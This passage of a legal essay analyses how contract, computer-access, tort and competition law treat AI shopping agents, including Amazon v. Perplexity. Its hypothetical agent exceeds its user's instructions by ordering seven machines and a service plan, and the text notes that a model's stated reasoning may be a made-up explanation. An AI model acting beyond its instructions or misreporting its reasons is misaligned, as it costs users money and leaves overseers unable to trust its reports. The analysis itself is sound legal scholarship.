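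Section 10 gives individuals a right to undo some errors. The Future of Privacy Forum treats this right as a reason for shopping agents to ask before they buy, which seems to assume that the right could cover an agent's mistakes. But the West Virginia Legislature's version, *Effect of change or error*, applies to an "error made by the individual" while dealing with the electronic agent of "another person". The other person's agent must also have given the individual no chance to prevent or correct the error.

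The typical case is a shopper who types 11 when she means 1, on a site that takes the order with no confirmation page. Maya's case differs because her agent, rather than Maya herself, dealt with the marketplace's software and made the error. If the checkout displayed the quantity and asked for confirmation, the agent also ignored a chance to correct the error.

Maya could reply that the seller is being inconsistent, because if her agent's order counts as her order, its error should count as her error. This is a fair point, but it fits the statute badly. An electronic agent by definition acts without an individual's review, so it would be strange if "the individual" in section 10 included the electronic agent. An individual's act and an electronic agent's act can bind the same person even though they are different kinds of act.

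Another argument is that the shopping agent is the provider's software. If Maya mistyped her own instruction and asked for seven machines, she would then have made an error while dealing with the electronic agent of "another person", the provider. But the conditions in the rest of the section, as the State of Minnesota publishes it, make this reading difficult. The buyer must promptly notify "the other person" that she did not intend to be bound by the record that person received, and must return the goods to that person or follow its reasonable instructions. Those words describe the seller, so they fit Maya's typing error only if the seller also provides the agent, as when a customer uses Amazon's assistant to buy something that Amazon itself sells.

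The wording also varies. The right in the Nevada Revised Statutes' *Effect of change or error* covers "an error made in dealing with the electronic agent of another person", without specifying who made it. A Nevada buyer would have a better argument, though the plainest reading is still that the natural person who wants to cancel did the dealing.

Under the usual wording, then, section 10 probably does not let Maya undo her agent's mistake. Even where the right to cancel applies, a buyer loses it by using the goods or receiving any benefit from them, so a shopper who ordered seven machines by mistake should leave all of them in their boxes. However, a seller cannot remove the right in its terms of service.

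A less familiar part of section 10 might suit AI agents better. If the parties have agreed on a security procedure to detect errors and only one of them follows it, that party can avoid the effect of any error the other would have caught by following it too. Buyers and sellers in a marketplace could agree that every agent will send a signed copy of its principal's limits and that the checkout will compare the order with them. If Maya's agent sent "one machine, $700" and the checkout skipped the comparison, she would have a ground for cancelling the seven machines without having to show that a human made an error. The seller might answer that the section covers only errors that occur "in a transmission between parties", and that the order arrived exactly as the agent sent it.

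If none of these provisions applies, then under section 10 the mistake is governed by the parties' contract and the ordinary law of mistake. American courts may release someone from a contract over a serious mistake about a basic assumption if the other side had reason to know of it, or if enforcement would be unconscionable. They will not do so if the mistaken party bore the risk of the mistake, and a seller would argue that anyone who sends software to shop overnight has accepted that risk. Maya would again have a much better case over the seven machines than over the service plan.

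### Quoine v. B2C2 and the search for a mind

Rules about mistake often depend on what the other party knew. In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal had to apply them to trades that no person knew about as they happened. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with a program that set its own prices. A fault on Quoine's side cut off the exchange's market data, and most of the usual orders disappeared. B2C2's program fell back on a default price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, another cryptocurrency, which was about 250 times the market rate. The exchange's software accepted that price while automatically closing out the positions of traders who had borrowed to invest. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

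Quoine argued that the contracts were void because the traders on the losing side had never meant to pay such prices. Under Singapore common law, this defence succeeds only if the other party actually knew of the mistake. The majority held that when programs make the contract, the court should look at the programmer's state of mind from the writing of the program up to the trade. B2C2's programmer had chosen the default price so that the program would always have a price to quote. He had not foreseen that other traders would accept it by mistake, and had not set out to exploit them, so the defence failed and B2C2 won.

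Lord Mance, a former judge of the UK Supreme Court, dissented. He would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades and the circumstances. Such a trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong. In his view, a company should not keep a windfall merely because it had arranged for no human to monitor the trades.

The majority's approach depended on the kind of program B2C2 used. Hoffman calls the case relatively easy because the software was deterministic, so the court could check the programmer's account against the code. Someone had typed in the default price for a reason.

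An AI agent built on a language model offers no equivalent. Nobody at the provider wrote a rule about washing machines, and the engineers who trained the model knew nothing about Maya or the marketplace. Maya knew what she wanted but not how the agent would behave. Given the same instruction again, the agent might order one machine.

Because Maya made the mistake, the relevant knowledge is the seller's. If an ordinary checkout program accepted her order, a court following *Quoine* would ask whether its programmer had foreseen mistaken bulk orders from households, and the answer would usually be no. If the seller used an AI sales agent, there might be no relevant programmer, but the sales agent's log might contain a remark that seven washing machines is a strange order for one household. A court would then have to decide whether that remark counted as the seller's knowledge even though no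 person had thought it.

Lord Mance's test avoids the problem because it depends on what a reasonable person in the seller's position would have made of the order. Article 8 of the model law similarly refers to what the other party could reasonably be expected to have known. UNCITRAL's working group also considered a rule for determining a party's state of mind from the system's design and the circumstances in which someone put it into operation, but left the matter to judges. The reasonable-person test seems better for non-deterministic agents because it gives an answer however the software works, and it gives sellers a reason to have their systems flag orders that a human clerk would have questioned.

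### Twelve thousand purchases in a weekend

Companies face the same problem on a larger scale. In the hypothetical case of the 12,000 weekend purchases, which Hoffman developed with Bridget McCormack of the American Arbitration Association, the company's misconfigured agent accepted a clause on supplier losses, and the staff kept the goods without noticing the clause.

Under the tool theory, the clause binds the company. Under the agency theory, the agent arguably lacked actual authority to accept it, but the company may have ratified the purchases by keeping the goods. Hoffman explains that, under the standard doctrine, a principal who knowingly accepts the benefit of an unauthorised deal takes on all its terms, including those she never saw. The company would reply that it did not know the deals were unauthorised. The suppliers would accuse it of wilful blindness, since it had software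 make thousands of contracts that it assigned nobody to read. Courts developed these rules for employees who might make a few bad deals before a supervisor noticed, and it is uncertain how much checking they would require of a company whose software makes thousands in two days.

The statutes would do little to help the company. UETA gives only individuals the right to undo an error. Article 8 would help the company against a supplier only if that supplier had reason to know that the company did not expect the clause, and a supplier whose terms were accepted without comment would usually have no such reason.

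Businesses can settle much of this in advance. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026), in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)*, have drafted clauses for the purpose in a joint project of the European Law Institute and UNCITRAL. The May 2026 version is a working draft that the institute's governing bodies have not approved, and it covers only contracts between businesses. By default, each party bears the legal effects of what its own system does. The parties then choose among four exceptions for an "unexpected outcome":

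- Under option A, such an outcome does not bind the party whose system produced it.
- Under option B, that party can object promptly if it could not reasonably have expected the action, but the outcome still binds it unless the other side agrees.
- Under option C, the party is free of the outcome and must promptly give notice, or it can choose to accept the deal.
- Under option D, the party loses its protection if it does not give prompt notice.

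Options A, C and D are more generous than article 8 because they apply even if the other side had no reason to suspect a problem. A supplier that agreed to one of them could lose a sale through no fault of its own. Two companies may accept that risk if each expects its own software to go wrong occasionally.

Much also depends on how the parties define an unexpected outcome. The draft offers three definitions: an action outside the contract's limits, an action the parties could not reasonably have expected, or an action that departs from the settings the user chose. For the weekend purchases, the first definition would protect the company if the contract barred agents from accepting such clauses. The third probably would not, because the agent followed the settings the company had wrongly given it. The company would also be in breach of another clause, in which each party warrants that its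 system's settings match the contract. Under option D, the company would also need to find the clause its agent had accepted, and do so soon after the weekend, so it would still have to check what the agent had bought.

### What the records can prove

All these rules depend on evidence of what the principal authorised and what the agent did. Hoffman distinguishes two kinds of record that people tend to lump together as the agent's log. A provenance record contains the agent's instructions, the limits on its authority, the tools it used and the commitments it made, with times and digital signatures. A fidelity record would be a trustworthy account of why the agent acted as it did. Hoffman thinks payment and software companies have largely worked out how to keep provenance records. Fidelity records may not exist for most current models.

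Hoffman adds that better technology may not steadily close this gap, because incentives can push a model's real reasoning out of the visible text. *Acting with AI* would have courts rely on a complete log of inputs, outputs, "intermediate reasoning steps" and tool calls. The log is worth preserving, but a court should not give all of its contents the same weight.

In Maya's case, the provenance record would show that she asked for one machine, that the agent ordered seven, and whether the checkout displayed the quantity. That is enough to establish that the agent exceeded its instructions, and it is good evidence of what the seller had reason to notice. A line in the agent's reasoning such as "the user may need spares" would add very little, because it might be the cause of the error or a made-up explanation.

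The service plan is harder to resolve from the records because Maya gave no instruction about it. The agent may have written that she would value the protection, but the legal test is whether someone in its position could reasonably have believed that. A court can answer this from the instruction she did give, the price and what shoppers usually do, without relying on the agent's own account. If the log recorded that the provider had told its agent to favour service plans for a commission, that entry would also be a provenance record and would strengthen Maya's claim against the provider.

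When a dispute is about what a contract means, the contract's text may be better evidence than the agent's explanations. Arbel and Hoffman (2026), in *Generative Gap Filling*, took real contracts, hid a term that the parties had negotiated, and asked people and language models to predict it from the rest. Members of the public were right about half the time, practising lawyers 59% of the time and the models 88% of the time. The models' accuracy fell to about 60% when the parties had chosen an unusual term. This is a serious limitation for contracts between AI agents, which may contain odd terms that no person chose. The method also predicts only what a contract is likely to say, so it cannot show whether Maya had allowed her agent to agree to it.

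## Whether a seller may turn an agent away under present law

The marketplace could have blocked Maya's agent, and her order would then have raised no questions of authority or mistake. In the United States, a private seller can refuse most customers for most reasons, so the marketplace would usually have been within its rights. The law is less clear about what a seller can do when an agent enters against its wishes. The leading American decision on this is *Amazon v. Perplexity*, in which Amazon asked a federal court for an order to keep an agent out.

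### How the dispute began

Perplexity, an AI company, makes Comet, a web browser that runs on the user's computer like Google Chrome. Comet includes an optional AI agent, the Assistant. Smith's opinion for the appeals court in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc.* (2026) describes how the Assistant shops. When a user asks for an item on Amazon.com, the Assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. The browser then requests the next page from Amazon. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly.

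Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive both before and after Comet's release that the company's AI products could not enter its store. The dispute was mainly about identification. A browser sends each website a short label, the user-agent string, that describes the software making the request. Perplexity chose not to use a label that would reveal the Assistant, and it had an obvious reason not to, since Amazon could then have blocked it. In its cease-and-desist letter of October 2025, Amazon accused Perplexity of intentionally evading identification and so interfering with Amazon's management of security risks. In its complaint, which Educated Guesswork quotes, Amazon alleged that the agent "covertly poses as a human customer". The two companies disagree about whether Perplexity knowingly changed the label after Amazon first managed to block the Assistant.

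Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the federal anti-hacking statute, and a similar California law. The CFAA is mainly a criminal statute, but it also lets victims sue. Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorisation, or beyond what it was authorised to do, and obtained information by doing so. It also had to show a loss of at least $5,000 within a year.

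In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that would have kept the Assistant out of the store until trial. She had indicated at the hearing that the case was close. In her written order she found "strong evidence" that Perplexity entered password-protected accounts with the users' permission but without Amazon's. She counted the hours Amazon's employees had spent detecting and blocking Comet towards the $5,000. Perplexity had argued that it would lose its head start in AI shopping, but Chesney answered that Comet would still work on other websites, as Courthouse News reported. The injunction never took effect because the appeals court paused it about a week later, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

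### Why the appeals court lifted the injunction

When the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals heard the case in June, the judges wanted to know who had "accessed" Amazon. Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be giving Perplexity a key, which Perplexity then used to enter Amazon's computers. "Much of this case turns on the proper analogy," Tung said, according to a report carried by Stockopedia. Perplexity instead compared Comet with Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a shopper's address and card details at checkout. Amazon replied that Safari does not navigate a store on its own, and that Perplexity's servers were directing the Assistant as it navigated.

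On 4 August 2026 the court sided with Perplexity. It began with the wording of the CFAA, which punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer. Smith read "whoever" to mean a person, relying on a dictionary and on a definition from the federal firearms laws that also includes companies. The court considered the Assistant, "however advanced", a tool that cannot itself access anything.

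That step did not clear Perplexity, because a company counts as a person under the same definition. The court therefore asked whether Perplexity had used the Assistant to gain access. The Supreme Court had explained in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) that access means entering a computer system or a part of it, such as a file or database. Perplexity received screenshots and sent instructions, but on the evidence so far the user, not Perplexity, had entered Amazon's servers, with the Assistant's help.

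Each side had relied on an earlier case about Facebook, and Smith found that neither was a close match. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit held a company liable under the CFAA. Power Ventures let people see their contacts from several social networks on one page and, with its users' permission, caused promotional messages to go out through Facebook. It continued after Facebook told it to stop. This looks very similar to Perplexity's conduct, but the Ninth Circuit had focused on whether Power Ventures had authorisation and had assumed that it "accessed" Facebook. In *Meta v. BrandTotal* (2022), a district court refused to impose liability for a browser extension that recorded what Facebook sent to users as they browsed. Perplexity wanted the same treatment for data that reached it through a user's computer, but BrandTotal's extension collected data passively, whereas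 the Assistant navigates the store.

The court found further support in the rule of lenity, under which courts read an ambiguous criminal statute in the defendant's favour. If Perplexity were committing a computer crime, its users might be guilty of conspiracy or of aiding the crime. The court thought it unlikely that Congress meant to expose people to prosecution for shopping with Comet.

Amazon's California claim failed for the same reason, but this is the least convincing part of the opinion. California's law also covers a person who causes a computer "to be accessed", and it defines access to include causing input to a computer. A company whose servers send a browser its next instructions seems to fit that description better than the federal one. Smith acknowledged that the state definition might be broader but held that the user was still the person responsible. California's courts can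 disagree, since a federal court's reading of state law does not bind them.

The court was also unimpressed by Amazon's evidence of harm. Amazon said the Assistant might not pick the best price or delivery method, but customers who chose to use it would not necessarily blame Amazon for that. Only one of the security risks Amazon's expert described involved a shopping website, and that website was not Amazon.com.

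### How far the ruling reaches

The decision depends heavily on the route the data took. That focus fits *Van Buren*'s idea of entering a system, though Amazon's security team might reasonably care more about who decides what to click than about which computer sends the request. A criminal statute is a poor place for a court to experiment with broader ideas of entry.

A small change in design could lead to a different result. An agent that shops while its user sleeps may run in its provider's data centre rather than on the user's laptop. If Maya's agent worked that way, the provider's servers would contact the marketplace directly, and the provider would look much more like Power Ventures. Smith expressly left open whether Perplexity might be liable on a record showing that it controlled the Assistant "in such a way as to gain entry". Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to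 Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) advises that agents with more autonomy, or more direct contact with a website's servers, could still create liability. Providers that want the ruling's protection therefore have a reason to run their agents on users' devices.

Eric Goldman, a law professor, worries that the legal line is unclear. In comments on McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), he compares the Amazon case with *Ticketmaster v. RMG*, a 2007 dispute over software that ticket brokers used to buy scarce concert tickets. The facts are murky, but as Goldman understands them, the brokers operated the software and RMG, the supplier, kept helping them. Ticketmaster won against RMG on several legal theories. That case could mean that Amazon should eventually win too, on other grounds, or the new ruling could mean that Ticketmaster should have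 pursued the brokers.

The court decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win its two computer-access claims. It did not consider whether Perplexity might be liable in tort (the law of civil wrongs) for what the Assistant does. It added in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service.

Amazon asked a larger group of Ninth Circuit judges to rehear the case. It argued that the panel had applied the wrong standard of review and that the ruling might "occupy the field" in an area with few precedents, according to Mealey's *Amazon Asks Ninth Circuit For En Banc Review Of Agentic AI Injunction* (2026). The court refused on 10 September, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported.

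Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint in the district court. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Amazon now relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something inconsistent with what Perplexity's own servers showed. The accusation could matter for more than Perplexity's honesty, because the August ruling applies only to the facts then before the court.

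### Terms of service

The footnote pointed Amazon to its Conditions of Use, which now have a section on agents. PPC Land's *Amazon forces shoppers into arbitration five years after dropping it* quotes the definition, which covers software that takes "autonomous or semi-autonomous action" for someone. An agent must identify itself at all times and stay out once Amazon has asked it to stop. PPC Land's *Amazon's new AI agent rules shake up sellers before March 4 deadline* reports that Amazon made similar rules in March 2026 for the software merchants use to manage their sales.

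eBay's rule is stricter. Its user agreement, as amended in February 2026, bans automated access without eBay's express permission and specifically mentions "buy-for-me agents" and systems that try to place orders without human review. An agent that announces itself may enter Amazon until Amazon objects. On eBay it needs permission first, so Maya's overnight purchase would break the agreement even if her agent were perfectly open about what it was.

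These clauses bind Maya more clearly than they bind her agent's provider, because she holds the account. Under Amazon's *Conditions of Use* (2025), account holders also agree on behalf of anyone else who shops through their accounts. The Ninth Circuit held that the user is the one who accesses the store, which would make the user the one who breaks the rule. When Amazon blocked Muse, Meta's assistant, it displayed a notice telling shoppers that an unauthorised agent violated conditions "to which our customers have agreed".

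A seller can respond to such a breach by cancelling the order or closing the account. Suing Maya would be less attractive, because she paid the full price for a washing machine and the seller would struggle to show a significant loss. Retailers also do not usually sue their customers. Her breach alone would not violate the CFAA, since the Ninth Circuit held in *United States v. Nosal* (2012) that breaking a rule about how one may use a computer system is not in itself a violation. She would face more legal risk if the marketplace had closed her account and she found another way in, because the decision in *Power Ventures* rested on access that continued after a clear refusal.

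The provider is the more useful defendant, and one of the two main ways to reach it is to sue for breach of contract, if it accepted the seller's terms itself. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit held that hiQ, a data company, had probably not violated the CFAA by collecting public LinkedIn profiles, but later that year a district court ruled that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. Courts have also stopped automated sales on this basis. In *Southwest Airlines v. Kiwi.com* (2021), a federal court in Texas enforced the airline's website terms against an online travel agency that was selling Southwest tickets without permission. United now restricts agents on its own platforms and could cite that case.

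If the provider never accepted the seller's terms, the seller could sue it for inducing customers to break their contracts with the seller. The seller would generally need to prove that the provider knew of the contract, intended to bring about the breach and caused a loss. Perplexity can hardly deny knowing Amazon's position after the October letter, but Amazon may find it harder to prove a loss. Constantin reports Amazon's complaint that agents such as Muse bypass the personalisation of its shopping pages. Perplexity described the same interest less favourably in its appeal, arguing that Amazon wants to promote its own AI tools and "bombard" users with advertisements, according to Atkins (2026), in *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*.

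Goldman is uneasy about leaving the matter to contracts because, if more websites add such terms, ordinary people could incur serious legal liability by failing to check whether each site allows their software. But Amazon had made its wishes clear, and site operators need a legal way to block hostile traffic, though Goldman expects them to claim more power than they need. A clause like Amazon's, which allows an agent until the site objects, creates less risk of such liability than eBay's because the shopper or provider at least gets a warning.

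### Trespass to a computer

A seller without a contract claim might sue for trespass to chattels, an old tort that covers interference with movable property, in these cases the seller's servers. eBay used it against unwanted software in *eBay v. Bidder's Edge* (2000). Bidder's Edge collected listings from many auction sites so that shoppers could compare them, and its software sent eBay roughly 100,000 requests a day, at most about 1.5% of the requests eBay received. The court still ordered Bidder's Edge to stop using automated queries without permission, partly because eBay's system could suffer if other companies did the same.

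The Supreme Court of California required claimants to prove more in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003). Hamidi, a former Intel employee, sent six rounds of critical emails to thousands of the company's staff. Intel asked him to stop and tried to block the emails, but they did not damage or slow its computers. By four votes to three, the court held that this was not a trespass. A claimant must show that the defendant damaged or impaired the system, deprived the owner of it for a substantial time, or threatened to do so. The majority treated *Bidder's Edge* as consistent with this rule because the judge there had found a threat to the system's performance.

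After *Hamidi*, a trespass claim against a single shopping agent is unlikely to succeed in California. Comet loads pages through the user's browser, as the user would. Agents still place only a tiny share of online orders, although an agent comparing dozens of products may load more pages per order than a person would. Amazon spent money on tools to keep Comet out, and the district court counted that effort as a loss under the CFAA. The same effort would do little to support a trespass claim, because the *Hamidi* majority thought it circular to base the injury on the cost of preventing it. The claim would be stronger if enough agents used a seller's site to strain its servers, or if one provider's agents checked prices every few seconds. Limiting traffic would deal with that problem without excluding agents altogether.

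### The antitrust duty to deal

So far, sellers have been the ones seeking legal remedies. An agent provider seeking access to Amazon would probably try antitrust law, since Amazon both runs the store and offers its own shopping agent, but American antitrust law would give the provider little help. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Supreme Court rejected a claim that Verizon had broken antitrust law by giving rivals poor access to its telephone network. The court reaffirmed that even a monopolist can generally choose its business partners. It worried that forced sharing would discourage investment and require judges to set prices and terms.

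The main exception comes from *Aspen Skiing* (1985). The owner of three of Aspen's four ski mountains ended a long-standing joint lift ticket with its smaller rival, then refused to sell its tickets to the rival even at full retail price. Its willingness to give up sales suggested that it was trying to destroy a competitor. In *Trinko*, the court placed *Aspen Skiing* "at or near the outer boundary" of antitrust liability.

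As in Aspen, a marketplace that turns away Maya's agent refuses a customer who would pay the listed price, and it may lose the sale. But Amazon told Perplexity to keep its products out before Comet launched, so Amazon did not end an established arrangement. Amazon can also point to security and advertising revenue as business reasons for the refusal. A provider would have a better case if a dominant marketplace had allowed its agent for years and then blocked it when launching a competing one. An agreement among rival retailers to exclude agents would raise a separate and more serious antitrust problem.

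### Platform rules in Europe and a standoff in China

European Union law restricts large platforms more than American law does. The Digital Markets Act imposes duties on companies that the European Commission designates as gatekeepers, including Amazon, whose marketplace has been covered since 2023. Under article 6(9), a gatekeeper must give a user, or a third party she authorises, free and continuous access to the data she has provided or generated on the platform. An EU shopper could use this to let her agent see her order history. But no article of the Act expressly requires a gatekeeper to let outside software place an order.

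EU competition law may go further. In 2025 the European Court of Justice ruled on Google's refusal to make an app for charging electric cars work with Android Auto, its system for car dashboards. The court held that when a dominant company has developed a platform for others to use as well as itself, it can abuse its position by refusing to make the platform work with another firm's app, even if the app could survive without it. The company may still refuse if compatibility would endanger the platform's security or integrity. To use this ruling against Amazon, an agent provider would first have to prove that Amazon is dominant in the relevant market. It could then argue that Amazon opened its marketplace to outsiders long ago. Amazon would answer that it opened the marketplace to merchants, not to other companies' shopping software.

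One prominent dispute in China played out before any court could rule on it. In December 2025 ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, released a phone assistant called Doubao that could operate other companies' apps for the user. People who tried it with WeChat, Tencent's messaging and payment app, reported being logged out. Tencent attributed this to existing security measures rather than a new block. Within days ByteDance disabled the assistant's ability to operate WeChat, and it later restricted the assistant's use in banking and payment apps. Chinese competition law might have supported either company. It bars internet businesses from disrupting one another's services, which could count against the assistant, and from making their products incompatible with a rival's in bad faith, which could count against a block.

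After the appeals court ruled against it, Amazon was in much the same position as Tencent. The Ninth Circuit had lifted the injunction, but the ruling did not require Amazon to serve agents, and Amazon blocked Muse ten days after the court refused to rehear the case. *Amazon v. Perplexity* concerns only one of the three meanings of market access, entry to the place of sale. The ruling makes it harder for a seller to sue under the anti-hacking laws but gives an agent no right to enter. The court did not decide whether a purchase made through the Assistant binds the user, or whether Amazon could charge her more for using the Assistant.

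## The argument for equal access

The argument that Maya's agent should have a right to enter the marketplace starts from Maya's position, not the software's:

1. Maya may buy a washing machine here.
2. An agent acting within her instructions exercises her entitlement and claims none of its own.
3. How a person exercises an entitlement is her own choice, unless it harms others.
4. So the seller should treat the agent as it would treat Maya.

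The second step is the delegation principle that Pattison and colleagues defend. Their conclusion is weaker than the fourth step, because they would let a platform restrict agents that pose a concrete risk. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to strict equality. Under its "agent-as-human-proxy principle", an agent has the same access and obligations as the person it represents. Maya's agent can read any page that she can read for free, but she still has to pay for a subscription if she would need one to read the page herself.

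### Does Maya have a right to delegate?

"Maya may buy here" could mean that the marketplace is willing to sell to her, or that it has a duty to. The marketplace is willing, but a willing seller can attach conditions. A cash-only shop does not wrong a customer who would rather use a card, and eBay's rule against unapproved "buy-for-me" agents is the same kind of condition. A duty to sell would support the conclusion much better, but most private sellers have no such duty.

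Supporters of equal access therefore have to argue that Maya should have a right she now lacks. They could extend the innkeeper's old duty to serve all comers. One traditional reason for that duty was that a traveller turned away at night might have nowhere else to go. A marketplace that dominates online shopping is in a somewhat similar position, but an ordinary appliance shop is not.

Zhang and Xu offer an economic argument instead. Suppose the agent provider spends months adapting its software to the marketplace's returns system, and Maya spends an evening teaching the agent her preferences. The marketplace can then threaten to block the agent unless it gets a share of the benefits. Economists call this a hold-up problem. If Maya and the provider expect this, they will invest less, and the agent will be worse. A protected right to delegate removes the threat.

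The same model also provides a reason against an unconditional right. A provider bears only part of the loss if its agent leaks other people's data or weakens the marketplace's defences against fraud, so it will spend too little on prevention. Zhang and Xu find that user control works better where most of the value comes from the efforts of users and providers, and platform control works better where security and harm to third parties matter most. Their simulations use assumed values, so they cannot show which case applies to a shopping site.

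### Gym cards and shopping errands

One objection to equal access is that sellers may refuse human delegates, so it is unclear why they should have to accept AI agents. For example, a gym that admits Maya can turn away a friend who has borrowed her membership card. Pattison and colleagues answer that the friend gets something she would otherwise have had to pay for, so the gym may lose a customer, whereas an AI agent gets no private benefit from the visit and would never have bought a membership.

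This answer works well for ordinary shopping. If a friend picks up a washing machine for Maya, the shop loses no sale, and shops rarely object to such errands. But sellers can have other reasons to refuse a delegate. A gym may want to know who is using its equipment in case someone gets hurt, and a concert promoter may limit each fan to two tickets so that more people can attend. If the promoter may enforce that limit against a human delegate, it may enforce it against an agent too.

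The agent may not benefit from the visit, but its provider might. The provider could charge Maya a subscription, which is no more objectionable than a personal shopper's fee and costs the marketplace nothing. It could also keep the prices, stock levels and reviews that the agent collects while comparing washing machines, which would help it build a rival shopping service.

Providers can be customers too. Pattison and colleagues point out that publishers now sell AI companies access to articles, including articles that a chatbot fetches to answer a user's question. If a newspaper subscriber could send an agent to fetch the same articles under her own subscription, the newspaper might lose a sale to the agent's provider. The reply about private benefit therefore holds only if the provider keeps nothing from the visit beyond what the user's task requires, and a seller would find that hard to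 check.

Pattison and colleagues also compare an agent to a web browser. They argue that a website should treat Maya the same whether she uses Chrome, Firefox or an agent. The appeals court in *Amazon v. Perplexity* likewise called Perplexity's agent a tool. But a browser shows Maya the washing machines and leaves the choice to her, whereas her agent chooses one. The delegation principle covers only an agent that stays within its instructions. The marketplace cannot see those instructions, so it cannot tell when an agent has exceeded them, for example by ordering seven machines instead of one.

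### Who pays if nobody sees the advertisements?

Many online services are free or cheap because advertisers pay for people's attention. A marketplace, for example, may sell the top places in its search results. Maya's agent might never load those advertisements, and if it did, no person would see them. Zhang and Xu include bypassed advertising among a platform's legitimate reasons for regulating automated use. If enough shoppers sent agents, the marketplace might raise its fees to replace the lost advertising revenue, and people who shop for themselves would bear part of that cost.

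Pattison and colleagues reply that people may already use ad blockers. They argue that an agent has the same effect on advertising revenue, so protecting one style of advertising would not justify a ban. They add that the complaint "rings rather hollow" from large platforms, which have themselves been accused of reusing publishers' content and depriving them of income. That may be fair to the platforms, but it doesn't address the small publishers who would also lose advertising revenue.

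The comparison with ad blockers supports Maya's freedom to send an agent, but it does not show that the marketplace has a duty to admit it. People are free to block advertisements, but websites are also free to turn those people away, and some news sites ask visitors to switch off their ad blockers before reading. Shopping agents may also affect a marketplace's business more than ad blockers do, because a shopper with an ad blocker still looks at the page and may notice a matching dryer, whereas Maya is asleep while her agent shops and does not see the page at all.

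A better reply is that shoppers don't owe a shop their attention. Maya could visit the marketplace herself and ignore every sponsored listing, and the marketplace would earn no more from her visit than from her agent's. Losing income it only hoped for is not the kind of harm that justifies restricting her. The marketplace still makes money when she buys the washing machine.

This reply is less convincing for a free news site, which may earn money from visits only through advertising. Bandara and colleagues cite figures that about 60% of Google searches end without a click and that publishers report falls of 70–80% in organic (unpaid) traffic. Those losses mostly concern search and AI-written answers rather than shopping agents, but they suggest that a site can lose its audience quickly once software reads on people's behalf.

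Both groups suggest that agents could pay money in place of the attention that human readers give to advertising. Bandara and colleagues propose subscriptions metered in tokens, the small units of text that language models process, and would distinguish personal from commercial use. Pattison and colleagues expect agents to negotiate small payments for the content they read. A fee that only replaces the lost advertising income could be seen as holding an agent to an obligation equivalent to a human reader's, even though charging only agents looks like a breach of equal access. It would be difficult to stop sites from charging more than that.

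### Platforms that run their own agents

The argument from competition applies to platforms that offer their own shopping agent while keeping others out, and it does not depend on Maya having a prior right to buy. In a brief supporting Perplexity, the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) and four other organisations argued that Amazon had an incentive to do this. Perplexity's agent could compare Amazon's prices with those of other stores, but it would be much less useful if it had to leave out the world's largest seller. According to the brief, Amazon's own assistant covered only products sold on Amazon, though the "Buy For Me" button weakens that contrast.

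The brief also describes how airlines such as Southwest used legal threats and lawsuits against services that compared fares. It cites an estimate by the law professor Charles Duan that weaker comparison services cost consumers $7.3 billion a year. Some fares were more than 20% higher as a result. The estimate concerns airfares, however, and excluding agents from a general marketplace could have a smaller or larger effect.

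Goodman (2026) makes a broader version of the argument in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation*. Recommendation algorithms let platforms control what people see, and agents could extend that control to what people do. An independent agent, by contrast, could help its user find better deals and avoid manipulative page designs. Whether it would do so depends on its provider's incentives. An agent that earns commissions from one retailer would be independent of the marketplace but not loyal to Maya.

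Existing law may cover a few of the worst cases. Pattison and colleagues cite *C.R. Bard v. M3 Systems* (1998), in which a company's redesign of its biopsy gun shut out other firms' needles. A marketplace that rebuilt its checkout solely to break outside agents might face a similar antitrust claim. Pattison and colleagues also suggest that a platform could be deceiving consumers if it promised open access while secretly slowing their agents down. Neither theory would help much against a platform that openly banned agents and gave a plausible security reason.

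The competition argument is more persuasive than the argument from delegation, but it covers fewer sellers. It doesn't justify making a small shop admit agents if the shop has no agent of its own and little market power. It also doesn't settle which remedy is best. A law could require a dominant marketplace to admit outside agents, or it could only forbid the marketplace from giving its own agent better access than others. Under the second rule, the marketplace could comply by excluding every agent, including its own.

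### Shoppers who need an agent

For Maya, an agent is a convenience. Another shopper might be unable to use a mouse, or might lose her place whenever a checkout has several screens. If an agent is her only practical way to complete an order, a shop that bans agents also prevents her from buying there.

Pattison and colleagues support the delegation principle with a medical analogy that fits this shopper better than it fits Maya. A surrogate can make decisions for a patient who cannot make them herself. The surrogate exercises the patient's authority, so blocking the surrogate also blocks the patient.

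The Electronic Frontier Foundation warned in its brief for Perplexity that Amazon's reading of the anti-hacking law would let websites forbid screen readers, which read pages aloud, and other tools for people with disabilities. This is a good reason not to treat the makers of such tools as hackers. The brief does not show how many people need an agent to shop, or how often a screen reader would be enough.

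Disability law could require a seller that bans outside AI agents to make an exception for a disabled customer. The Americans with Disabilities Act requires businesses open to the public to make reasonable changes to their policies where a disabled customer needs them, although US courts disagree about how far the Act covers online stores. Britain's Equality Act similarly requires service providers to make reasonable adjustments. A marketplace could answer that its site already works with a screen reader, or that its own assistant can place the order. If either is true, it may not have to admit an outside agent.

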